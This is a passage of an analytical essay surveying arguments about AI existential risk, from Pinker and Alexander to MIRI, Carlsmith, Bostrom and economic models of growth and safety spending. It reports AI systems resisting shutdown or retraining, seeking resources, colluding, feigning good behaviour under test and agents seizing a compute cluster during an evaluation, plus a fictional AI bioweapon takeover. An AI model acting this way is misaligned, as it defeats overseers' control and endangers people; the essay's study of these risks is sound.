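Steven Pinker set out a similar position in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and his arguments come from psychology as well as engineering.

He holds that intelligence is a set of mechanisms, each good at some problems and bad at others, so it makes little sense to extrapolate a single quantity from mice to people to superintelligence. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* develops this point, recalling that the psychologist Edwin Boring conceded in 1923 that intelligence, as a measurable capacity, is simply what the tests test. Two AI researchers later collected more than 70 expert definitions of intelligence. The essay objects that Aschenbrenner assumes a single scale when he ranks language models as preschooler, elementary schooler and smart high schooler. Hanania, who published an email exchange with Pinker, suggests that people who find such a scale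 natural had to defend IQ research against silly objections, and may then have applied its single scale to animals and machines.

Pinker's second claim is that knowledge comes from observation and experiment. However clever a system is, it can't deduce the side effects of a new drug by reasoning alone, because somebody has to give the drug to patients and wait. Reading the whole internet isn't enough either, because the internet contains only what people have already recorded. This is a sound argument against the idea that a machine could quickly become all-knowing. But a machine could be dangerous with far less knowledge, for instance by using what people already know about computer security or viruses faster and more thoroughly than they do.

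He also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. Humans evolved through competition, so their reasoning comes with an urge to beat rivals and collect resources. Engineers design AI systems and can leave that urge out. He cites women as a counterexample to the idea that intelligent beings must become ruthless conquerors.

Finally, Pinker thinks that engineers build in safety as they go. He borrows Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" but just call it "building bridges." Pinker argues that the disaster stories require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. But engineers learned to build bridges partly from ones that fell, and Russell himself uses the comparison to argue that AI researchers ought to treat safety as part of their job and mostly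 haven't.

### The exchange with Scott Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. According to Shapira in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, the stakes were $5,000 against $1,000. Pinker declined and published an open letter in the magazine *Quillette* on 26 September.

According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese news report on the letter, Pinker repeated his argument that scenarios such as the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with a desire for control. He conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and that he hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He takes seriously the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and thinks careful safety engineering, with independent oversight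 and human control, will do more to reduce them than talk of doom.

Alexander answered the letter's arguments in order, beginning with the one about quantity, which he answered without relying on deeper philosophical claims. He wrote that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6. He accepted that progress will level off eventually, but said nobody has given a good reason why it should do so just below human ability.

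Alexander then argued that a single scale of intelligence is more defensible than Pinker allows. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor called *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and in primates, and across animal species. For AI, Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests as different as grammar, trivia and programming. He accepts that AI abilities are still uneven, but he expects a system that keeps improving to eventually beat people even at the things it does worst.

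Alexander also cited a 2017 spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues, which argues that machines can never be larger than humans because size isn't one quantity. A snake, for example, is long but not tall, and a bubble has a large surface but little substance. The conclusion is false, since a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can meaningfully compare minds, but it does less to show that a higher score brings power over people. The common factor may partly reflect newer models getting more data and computing power for every subject at once, and it doesn't identify which abilities would let a machine defeat human opposition. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* makes this objection to the comparison of humans with gorillas, which Bostrom used in a 2015 radio interview. It argues that anyone who uses the gorillas to predict the human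 future should specify what the machine can do and how that turns into power over people who resist. Pessimists can answer by naming concrete abilities, such as breaking into computers or designing viruses, and their case is stronger when they do.

Pinker's second claim in the same passage was that any intelligent system is limited by what it can learn through observation and experiment. Alexander's evidence about test scores doesn't refute this claim either, because a strong general factor of intelligence wouldn't make a clinical trial run any faster.

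Pinker's point about dominance refutes a claim that his opponents mostly don't make. They argue from instrumental convergence, which requires no lust for power. His remark that the paperclip story assumes a frantic pursuit of one goal is more relevant, because a system that balanced many aims, including respect for human instructions, would have less reason to take over. But his fourth claim takes for granted that engineers can reliably train such a system.

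Pinker's concession that AI companies release products recklessly makes that claim harder to defend. If they do, safety isn't an automatic result of engineering, and someone has to impose it. Alexander, who put the chance of extinction at 20% in June, wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Pinker wants independent oversight and accountability. Their positions are closer than their tone suggests, and they disagree mainly about whether the danger also justifies a slowdown.

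Pinker (2026) returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He opens with the more frightening of the two endings of *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. He notes that Alexander has put the risk of extinction between one in five and one in three, and that 2027, which the forecasters had called their most likely year, was about six weeks away.

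Pinker's jab is fair up to a point, since Alexander had just gone through Pinker's own failed predictions. But in the scenario, 2027 is the year AI overtakes its makers. The killing happens in mid-2030, as the passage Pinker quotes shows, and Pinker acknowledges that the forecasters' median dates were later than 2027. A missed date also wouldn't answer Alexander's main point, because AI that takes ten years longer than expected can still surpass human ability.

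### Many competing AIs

Most stories of an AI takeover feature one system that gets far ahead of all the others. If several companies have AIs of similar ability, an AI that tried to seize power would face rival AIs, and the governments and firms that use them, all with strong reasons to stop it.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh argues that one brilliant machine might not get far alone. He was asked whether Donald Trump is the most intelligent person in the world, if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, which gives him authority over many others. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. Dwarkesh therefore expects automated firms to beat everyone else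 "in normal capitalist ways", rather than a single AI to outthink the world.

That picture makes a sudden coup less likely, but it isn't obviously safe. Automated firms could outcompete the firms that people run without anyone attacking them. People could still live well if they owned shares in the automated firms and governments enforced their ownership, but both conditions would depend on institutions that might rely more and more on AI.

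Rival AIs might also cooperate. One reader replied to Dwarkesh that AIs face far fewer barriers to communicating with one another than with humans, and that a single AI is already a kind of group, since it can copy itself and transfer memories. Mounk raised a related worry with Kaplan, that the agents in this summer's incident had coordinated in real time. The incident shows that nobody can assume separate agents will act as checks on each other, though not that AIs from rival companies would collude, since those agents came from one company.

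Competition among the powerful has often done little for third parties. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European states that distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. The balance of power protected the states that belonged to it. Humans would gain from a balance among AIs only if some of those AIs reliably acted for them, so this argument still depends on alignment succeeding at least some of the time.

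### Which sceptical forecasts failed

Sceptics have a poor record of predicting what language models would be able to do. Alexander traces Pinker's doubts to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 Gary Marcus pointed out that models couldn't add one trophy to two trophies on a table, and Pinker doubted that larger models would fix such failures, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially.

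Zvi reports in *AI #189* that by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, after an average of about three hours of computing on each. By 26 November he was treating the Riemann Hypothesis as proved. Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians still have to confirm that such a proof states the right theorem, but the claim that language models could never do original mathematics was wrong.

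Forecasts of gradual progress have been more accurate than forecasts of sudden leaps, at least for older systems. The researcher Katja Grace found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), from Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, compares this finding with Yudkowsky's argument that AI might go from ordinary human ability to Einstein's almost at once, because the gap between them is tiny beside the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. Grace explains the slow progress by saying that harmful mutations can make people's abilities differ widely even though their brains share nearly the same design. Language models have improved much faster, going from failing simple questions about trophies to solving open problems in about four years. That leaves institutions less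 time to adapt than the chess record would suggest.

The forecast that AI's abilities would stay uneven has held so far. Zvi, who is very worried about AI, still calls it "remarkably bad" at writing, and Kan and colleagues found that one model was best at professional tasks but bad at software engineering. This fits Pinker's view of intelligence as a set of separate mechanisms, but Alexander also expects abilities to be uneven for a time before AI surpasses humans in every area.

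Narayanan and Kapoor's central forecast, that AI will take decades to transform the economy, is still unsettled. AI's results in mathematics don't refute it, because mathematics has almost none of the obstacles they describe. Nobody has to rebuild a factory or recruit patients to use a proof, and a computer can check it without putting anyone at risk. Medicine would be a harder test, since an AI-designed drug still has to go through trials.

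## The case that superintelligence would end human civilisation by default

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, think railways and electricity are poor guides to superintelligence, because neither could work against the people who built it. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. Bostrom was less certain in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome but that people might avoid it if they prepared.

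### From training to extinction

The 2025 book starts from how companies make AI. Engineers choose a learning procedure rather than writing a modern system's behaviour line by line. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until the network does well at its training tasks. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the method, who says designing the learning procedure is a bit like designing the principle of evolution. The engineers can read the numbers but mostly can't explain why the network produces a particular output, so they can't write the goal they want directly into it.

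Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Human ancestors who liked sweet and fatty food ate well, so natural selection favoured the taste. The taste was a *proxy*, something that matches the real target in one environment but may not in another. It stopped leading people to good nutrition once they invented junk food. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training will give AI systems proxies too, and that nobody will know which ones until the systems have many more options.

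MIRI then argues that few goals have human welfare as their best outcome. Suppose an AI valued approving replies from users. Living people are a slow and resource-intensive source of approval, and a simple program could produce far more of it. MIRI compares possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose. Transformer's *Book Review* objects that MIRI can't explain why humans keep monkeys around. MIRI could answer that some people care about monkeys, and that human activity threatens many monkey species anyway. MIRI also doesn't expect people to survive by being useful. Horses did useful work until engines did it better, and after that their numbers depended on how much people liked them.

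The last part of the case is that a superintelligence would win. MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, getting through about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts part of Pinker's point about experiments, agreeing that the scientists wouldn't invent things ten thousand times as fast because tests take time. But they could plan as the designers of space probes do, with many simulations and few tests, and could work with microbes or tiny machines, which allow faster experiments. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes cancers, and people then depend on the AI to treat them.

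In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's reviewer finds this the easiest part to believe because she is a parent. Her five-year-old can't deceive her about the superglue, since a child doesn't know which clues expose the lie. That is a good reason to doubt that people could outwit a superintelligence. It doesn't show how quickly a superintelligence could get from a laboratory's computers to a working weapon, and Pinker's objection still has some force on that point.

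### Why different goals lead to the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument for instrumental convergence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special care. Bostrom generalised the claim in 2012, listing several things that would help with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping the goal, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and getting more resources.

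An AI whose only goal is to prevent as many cases of malaria as possible over the next fifty years would have a reason to stop its operators from switching it off next week, even with no fear of death, because it could prevent no more cases once it was off. It would also have a reason to resist being retrained to work on cancer, since that would lead to more malaria. Extra computers would help it model the spread of mosquitoes, and extra money would buy more nets. An AI whose only goal involved chess or paperclips would have much the same reasons to resist shutdown and retraining and to acquire resources.

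Simple arithmetic shows why the pattern is so general. Suppose the future could end in ten ways, one if the AI is switched off and nine if it stays on. If a goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, the top-ranked one has a 90% chance of requiring the AI to stay on. With a thousand outcomes, only one of which follows from being switched off, the chance is 99.9%.

Developers train AI systems on what people ask for rather than picking their goals at random, and one possible goal is to do the task and let the operators switch the system off. Instrumental convergence therefore describes what a capable agent would have reason to do if it cared about the future and didn't care about people. It doesn't establish how often training produces such an agent. An agent with a reason to seek power might also not try, if the attempt was likely to fail.

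### Agents that want less

The conclusion also doesn't follow for agents with short-sighted or limited aims. An AI that cared only about giving a good answer to the present question would gain nothing from controlling the world next year. An AI that wanted exactly ten paperclips would also seem to have no use for that control. Bostrom replied that an agent can never be completely sure it has reached such a target, so if it wants to make success as likely as possible, it could keep building instruments to check. His reply applies only to agents that care about the last tiny fraction of a per cent. An agent content with 99% confidence could stop, though nothing guarantees that it would reach 99% by modest means.

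A stronger reason to expect AI to pursue goals is that companies want to sell AI that can do long jobs. MIRI argues that finishing a long task in a world full of surprises is nearly the same as pursuing a goal, because the system must keep noticing obstacles and finding ways around them. An AI that aimed only to produce its next sentence couldn't run a two-year engineering project. The Argument's reviewer says the book barely defends this premise, even though most intelligent disagreement with the book begins with it. Many people expect companies to build a much better ChatGPT, which could help cure cancer without having any long-term aims.

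Agents took over OpenAI's computing cluster this year, which gives some support to both sides. They had only an evaluation to complete, so giving an AI a limited task doesn't guarantee that it will use limited means. But Christiano saw no wider ambition in them, which is what one would expect if their aims ended with the evaluation.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that AI systems could carry out long projects without having to be short-sighted if they follow instructions and refuse certain kinds of action, such as deceiving their operators or escaping to other computers, whatever the results. An honest accountant can manage a firm's money for decades without stealing any, even if she doesn't care much about the firm. Carlsmith thinks this approach tolerates more error than giving an AI a goal to pursue without limit, where a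 small mistake in the goal could ruin everything.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that obedient AI is a better near-term aim than a perfectly benevolent ruler, but they don't think anyone knows how to build it. Carlsmith concedes that an AI with some long-term aims might look for a way to take power without technically breaking any rule. He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on machines to turn down chances at power when they are smarter than people and have strange motives. His proposal weakens the argument from instrumental convergence by showing that a useful AI needn't pursue its goals by every available means, but it works only if the AI's refusals hold in situations that training never covered.

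### Losing control without a takeover

Humanity could also lose control of its future without any AI trying to seize it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions lose a reason to look after people, even if every AI does what its user asks.

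This could happen to a democratic government that raises much of its money by taxing wages, and so gains when people are healthy and well educated. If firms replaced most of their staff with AI, the government would come to depend on taxes from a few very profitable companies. When a minister had to choose between schools and power stations for data centres, the power stations would bring in more revenue.

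Meanwhile, ministries let AI draft regulations and decide routine cases because it works faster and makes fewer mistakes than officials do. After some years, no official understands the rules well enough to change them without its help. The police and the army automate as well, partly because rival states have done so. Governments that ignored their people used to risk strikes, tax revolts and soldiers who refused to fire, but none of these is now much of a threat. People can still vote, but a party that promised to reverse the changes would have to persuade voters who get much of their news and advice from AI to accept a poorer country with a weaker army.

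Kulveit and colleagues expect people's loss of influence in one area to weaken their influence in others. For example, voters might try to use the state to restrain companies, but those companies could pay for campaigns and shape public opinion. This process doesn't require a sudden takeoff. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread over decades, people would have more time to notice the process, but the slower pace wouldn't reverse the incentives.

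Owners and voters might still keep control. Pensioners produce little, yet they do well in many countries because the law protects their savings and they vote. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s, and its government still answers to its citizens. Voters could likewise tax AI companies to support people who own no shares in them.

These examples are only partly reassuring, because younger people run the states that protect pensioners, and Norway still needs Norwegians in its ministries and army. Owners might also hand over more and more decisions to AI because they would otherwise lose money to competitors who did.

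The argument is more convincing about people who own nothing than about humanity as a whole. If AI systems reliably obeyed their owners, a few owners could still agree to change course. That would be a terrible concentration of power, but some humans would be in charge. For everyone to lose control, every owner who slowed down would have to lose out to competitors, and all attempts at agreement would have to fail. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, Häggström gives gradual disempowerment as one reason he wouldn't want companies to go straight ahead with superintelligence even if somebody solved alignment.

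### The book's reviewers and the analogy with evolution

The 2025 book sold well. Zvi's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that it reached eighth place in Apple Books' nonfiction ranking and second in the UK. Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who also worry about superintelligence. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* calls the book a regression and recommends Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead. Alexander's *Book Review*, on Astral Codex Ten, recommends the book but doubts some of the details. It also describes a long quarrel between MIRI and the "incrementalists", who think moderate language keeps governments and industry willing to talk to them. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing and might respond to a plain warning.

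Much of the substantive dispute concerns evolution. Natural selection had an extremely simple target, the spread of genes, yet it produced creatures that use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that training for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. They also cite artificial sweeteners, but this example is weaker. As *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out, obesity harms health and fertility, so a sweetener without calories may bring people closer to evolution's target.

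Carlsmith raises a more serious objection. Natural selection couldn't make human ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness are from human writing before developers start to train their conduct, so the training can reinforce those concepts. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it, and MIRI likewise says that an AI can pass an ethics test without having human values.

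He also complains that pessimists treat it as a warning when a chatbot behaves badly in an unfamiliar situation but learn nothing from the many times one behaves well. The usual example is "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot that in 2023 tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier noted in September 2025 that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and that such open hostility had become extremely rare. MIRI answers that the training behind this improvement changes the surface of a system's behaviour but leaves its goals uncertain. Collier agrees that the same methods may not work on much more capable systems, but thinks the authors should have mentioned that the methods work now.

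She also points out that in 2006, when Yudkowsky still expected programmers to write AI by hand, he had already concluded that a superintelligence's values would be alien. If he would expect disaster either way, the fact that companies grow AI rather than write it matters less to his case than the book suggests. This doesn't make his conclusion false, but readers also need to hear his older reason for it, which was that an AI's values would change drastically as it improved itself.

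Evolution is good evidence that training a system on a simple target doesn't guarantee that its goal will match the target. But it is a single example, and it differs from AI training in ways that could matter a great deal, so we can't use it to estimate whether the chance of a mismatch is 20% or 99%.

### Only one attempt

Engineers usually make things safe by watching them fail and trying again. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity can't do this with superintelligence, because the first serious failure would leave nobody to try again. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith links this idea to the first moment when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

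Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses space probes to explain the problem. NASA's engineers knew they couldn't visit the Viking 1 lander on Mars to repair it, so they designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which cut off the radio link they needed to fix the mistake, and they never regained contact. An AI company that relies on its ability to retrain a system or switch it off would be in the same position if the system prevented either.

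His other space example is the Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapour leaked into the pipes over eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics involved far better than AI companies understand their systems, and it had experience with earlier probes, but no test on Earth could reproduce those eleven months.

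Critics answer that developers will have plenty of chances to learn before that moment. Carlsmith argues in the same essay that people might catch weaker AIs trying to take over, and that engineers landed astronauts on the Moon at the first attempt because they had practised in safer conditions. Sam Marks, a researcher quoted in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, thinks AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it.

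Yudkowsky replies that lending a man ten dollars doesn't show whether he can be trusted with a billion, because even a thief has good reason to return the ten. In the same way, an AI might behave well in an experiment because it couldn't win. Its inability to win is what makes the experiment safe, but also what makes it different from the real case. He gives a similar answer to people who hope that rival superintelligences would keep one another in check, since that plan also gets only one attempt.

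Both sides accept that some failures would be final, and MIRI doesn't claim that early experiments are useless. The two sides disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still hold for stronger ones. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay called this a quantitative disagreement that the essay's arguments can't settle, which seems right. The Mars Observer and the Moon landing show that preparation can fail or work, but not how often it would work for AI.

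Collier thinks the answer depends on how fast AI improves. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, lessons from one should mostly apply to the next. She complains that the book hardly defends the sudden takeoff that would prevent this. Yudkowsky told her that he doesn't think his arguments depend on a sudden takeoff. He is right that even slow progress eventually produces the first AI that could defeat humanity. But slow progress also makes that AI more like the systems people have already studied, which should lower the chance of failure. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, concludes that without a sudden takeoff MIRI's case may be plausible but isn't certain.

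Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that human science could solve every difficulty he lists if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

### Near-certainty and enough risk to act

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene aggressively and soon. For the five premises in the opening section to have a 90% chance of all being true, each would need a probability of about 98%, assuming the earlier ones hold. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that extinction doesn't depend on a single series of steps, because many different goals and events lead to it. This reply supports the claim that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be deadly more than it supports the claim that training will almost certainly give it the wrong goals.

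The philosopher William MacAskill pressed this point in an exchange with MIRI's Rob Bensinger under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger had written that MIRI considers present alignment research insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure that it would stay insufficient, even after AI systems close to human level had helped with it and people had gained extra time. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1–10%, and gives 1–40% as the range for a wider group that wants to try many safety measures at once. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, told Bensinger that the book emphasised its strongest claim without justifying it, when weaker claims mattered more for deciding what to do. Bensinger thought the areas of agreement, such as monitoring the computers that train AI, mattered far more than whether the risk was 20–50% or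 higher.

Many of the best-known people who warn about extinction don't claim to be nearly certain. Hinton has said he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, though in April 2024 he put the danger, without a time limit, at more than 50%. He and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, signed a 2023 statement that gives no probability but says reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

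Häggström complains that even professors confuse "there is a risk of X" with "X will happen", though people insure their houses against fire without expecting one. In his view, those who oppose stopping the AI race are relying on progress to stall or on alignment to turn out easy, and he would like them to say how likely they think each is.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, takes the danger very seriously but refuses to estimate the probability of catastrophe, because it depends on choices people haven't made yet. He had heard people at AI companies discuss this probability as if their own work had no effect on it. Part of his worry would remain even if a company built a perfectly safe superintelligence. Others could use the same ideas to build one without the safeguards, and a deep enough understanding of nature might include an easy recipe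 for killing everyone.

A probability of extinction well below 90% can justify drastic action. Nobody would let a plane take off with even a 5% chance of crashing. But the probability still affects how much people should give up to reduce the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban, under which owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 would be illegal without international monitoring. If extinction is otherwise nearly certain, almost any sacrifice is justified for a ban that has some chance of working. If the risk is 5%, governments also have to weigh the medical advances they would delay and the danger of a war over a secret data centre. They would also have to consider MacAskill's worry that a badly run ban could let other companies catch up with the leaders, so that more companies would be competing if the race resumed before anyone had solved alignment.

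## The case that the outcome depends on the order and pace of discovery

Some people who take the danger of extinction seriously still want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, because they think it could do more good than any earlier invention. They think the outcome depends a lot on what people invent first and how long people take between steps. They are less certain of disaster than MIRI, and they don't share Deutsch's view that slowing down is itself the danger.

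In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says he thinks powerful AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. By then people might prevent nearly all infectious disease, eliminate most cancers and live twice as long. Like Pinker, he thinks experiments and clinical trials would still take time.

Amodei's company sells AI, so he has a financial reason to be hopeful. But Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also expects cures for all diseases and treatments that make old people young again. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so people aren't safe in a world without superintelligence.

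### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls and no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. They can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

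In his main example, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have tried to keep the easy method secret, but other physicists would have worked it out sooner or later. Governments could have confiscated batteries and banned glass, but some people would have hidden theirs. In a world of billions, a few would have used the bomb out of hatred or curiosity, or for ransom.

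Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world economy that lasts over a decade. Either could happen without an existential catastrophe.

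Besides a cheap weapon, a black ball could be a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first, so that even peaceful governments have a reason to attack. It could also be something profitable that does a little damage each time, as burning coal does, until the total is ruinous. People could also destroy themselves by mistake. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't contribute. Their predecessors had correctly calculated that an atomic explosion wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere, and Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation instead.

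He then imagines that the earlier calculation had left a 1% chance of burning the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. The leaders of the American project would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead because they feared that Hitler wouldn't wait. An AI company is in a very similar position if it thinks its next system might be dangerous and its competitors might be careless.

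The urn shows how a civilisation could destroy itself without being stupid or wicked, but not how likely this is. Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Under his general remedy, governments would need to watch everyone in real time to protect the world against every black ball of the "easy nukes" kind. A government with that power could become a permanent tyranny, which would count as an existential catastrophe on the broad definition.

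### Does protection keep up?

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) similarly argues that as people understand the world better, ordinary individuals and small groups gain more power to help and to harm. He calls the easy recipe he worried about in 2023 a "recipe for ruin", meaning one cheap and simple enough for a small group to follow. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get weapons that could kill nearly everyone. Nielsen thinks a similar group would find this much easier today.

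Nobody knows of such a recipe now, but Nielsen doesn't find that very reassuring. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander who had taught physics and chemistry, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. Without modern physics, it seems absurd that two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when put together in the right way.

Optimists point out that over the past four centuries, violence between people has fallen and most people have become much safer, even though science has given individuals far more power. Societies have developed laws, police forces and habits of cooperation alongside their weapons. On this view, each discovery brings some protection as well as some danger, and so far the protection has outweighed the danger.

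Nielsen accepts the record but treats it as an achievement that people may not repeat. He says a society can supply too little safety, particularly where companies can't make money from it. He wants people to speed up safety and capability together, which he calls "coceleration".

Like the record of failed predictions of catastrophe, this record is weak evidence about a recipe for ruin, since one success by one group would be enough. But Nielsen admits that his belief that such recipes exist rests on intuition. He suspects that physicists and chemists share it more often than economists because they have a better sense of what the physical world might allow. Even if so, that doesn't help an economist check whether the physicists are right.

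### Choosing what comes first

If some inventions protect people against others, the order in which they arrive matters. This is the idea behind differential technological development, which Bostrom first proposed in 2002. Changing the order can help even if people will eventually invent everything they can. Nielsen gives the example of an effective missile shield, which would protect a country much better if it arrived before the country's enemies had long-range missiles than after.

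Some applications are fairly easy to identify. Bostrom would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth an easier route to a bomb. He would encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. He wants people to think twice before speeding up the spread of machines that make DNA.

AI is hard to sort into safe and dangerous parts. Nielsen argues that practical work on alignment also speeds AI up. Users could easily get Microsoft's early chatbot Tay to do terrible things, and he thinks few people would have paid attention to ChatGPT if it had behaved the same way. The training that made ChatGPT polite also made it attractive to customers and investors. Nielsen is torn about whether researchers who worry about AI should do this work, because people need it to learn how to build safe systems, but it also makes dangerous systems arrive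 sooner.

In Bostrom's original picture, the colour of every ball comes as a complete surprise, so nobody can choose to draw the white ones first. He therefore adds that balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and strings tying them together, so that drawing one pulls out others. He also replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors who all want gold and glory. If one researcher declines to work on something dangerous, another may do it a year later.

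The extra year may be enough to build a defence, but Bostrom accepts that differential development can't solve the problem if defence remains harder than attack no matter how long people work on it.

### When faster growth lowers the risk

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later developed with Philip Trammell, gives an economic reason why speed might help. In the model, as Jones summarises it in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the risk of extinction rises with total consumption and falls with the effort people put into reducing it. As people get richer, another holiday or a larger house adds less to their lives, while staying alive becomes more valuable to them, so they become willing to spend a larger share of their income on safety.

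Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could raise the risk each year but still lower the total risk by shortening this period.

Suppose, for illustration, that the perilous period would last 100 years with a 0.5% risk of extinction each year, for a total risk of about 39%. If growth were twice as fast, the period would last 50 years, and the total risk would fall to about 33% even if the yearly risk rose to 0.8%. This faster growth would raise the total risk only if it more than doubled the yearly risk.

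Aschenbrenner's argument works better for dangers that last as long as people remain at a certain stage, such as a large stock of nuclear weapons, than for dangers that come from taking the next step. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates the two for AI. *State hazard* is the danger of having a system of a given ability in use, and it builds up month by month. *Step hazard* is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties are not yet known. Moving faster shortens people's exposure to state hazard, but they must still take every step, and with less knowledge about safety. If the steps account for most of the danger from superintelligence, the argument gives little reason to hurry towards building it.

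The argument also depends on people buying the safety they can afford. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much they should be willing to pay. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. Spread over twenty years, that could justify spending about 5% of national income a year, depending on how well the spending worked. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of national income to deal with a 0.3% risk of death from Covid.

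One per cent of the American economy is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he teaches, that the right amount to spend on protection from AI is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The United States can already afford much more protection but hasn't bought it, which counts against the view that growth automatically brings safety.

### How much risk is growth worth?

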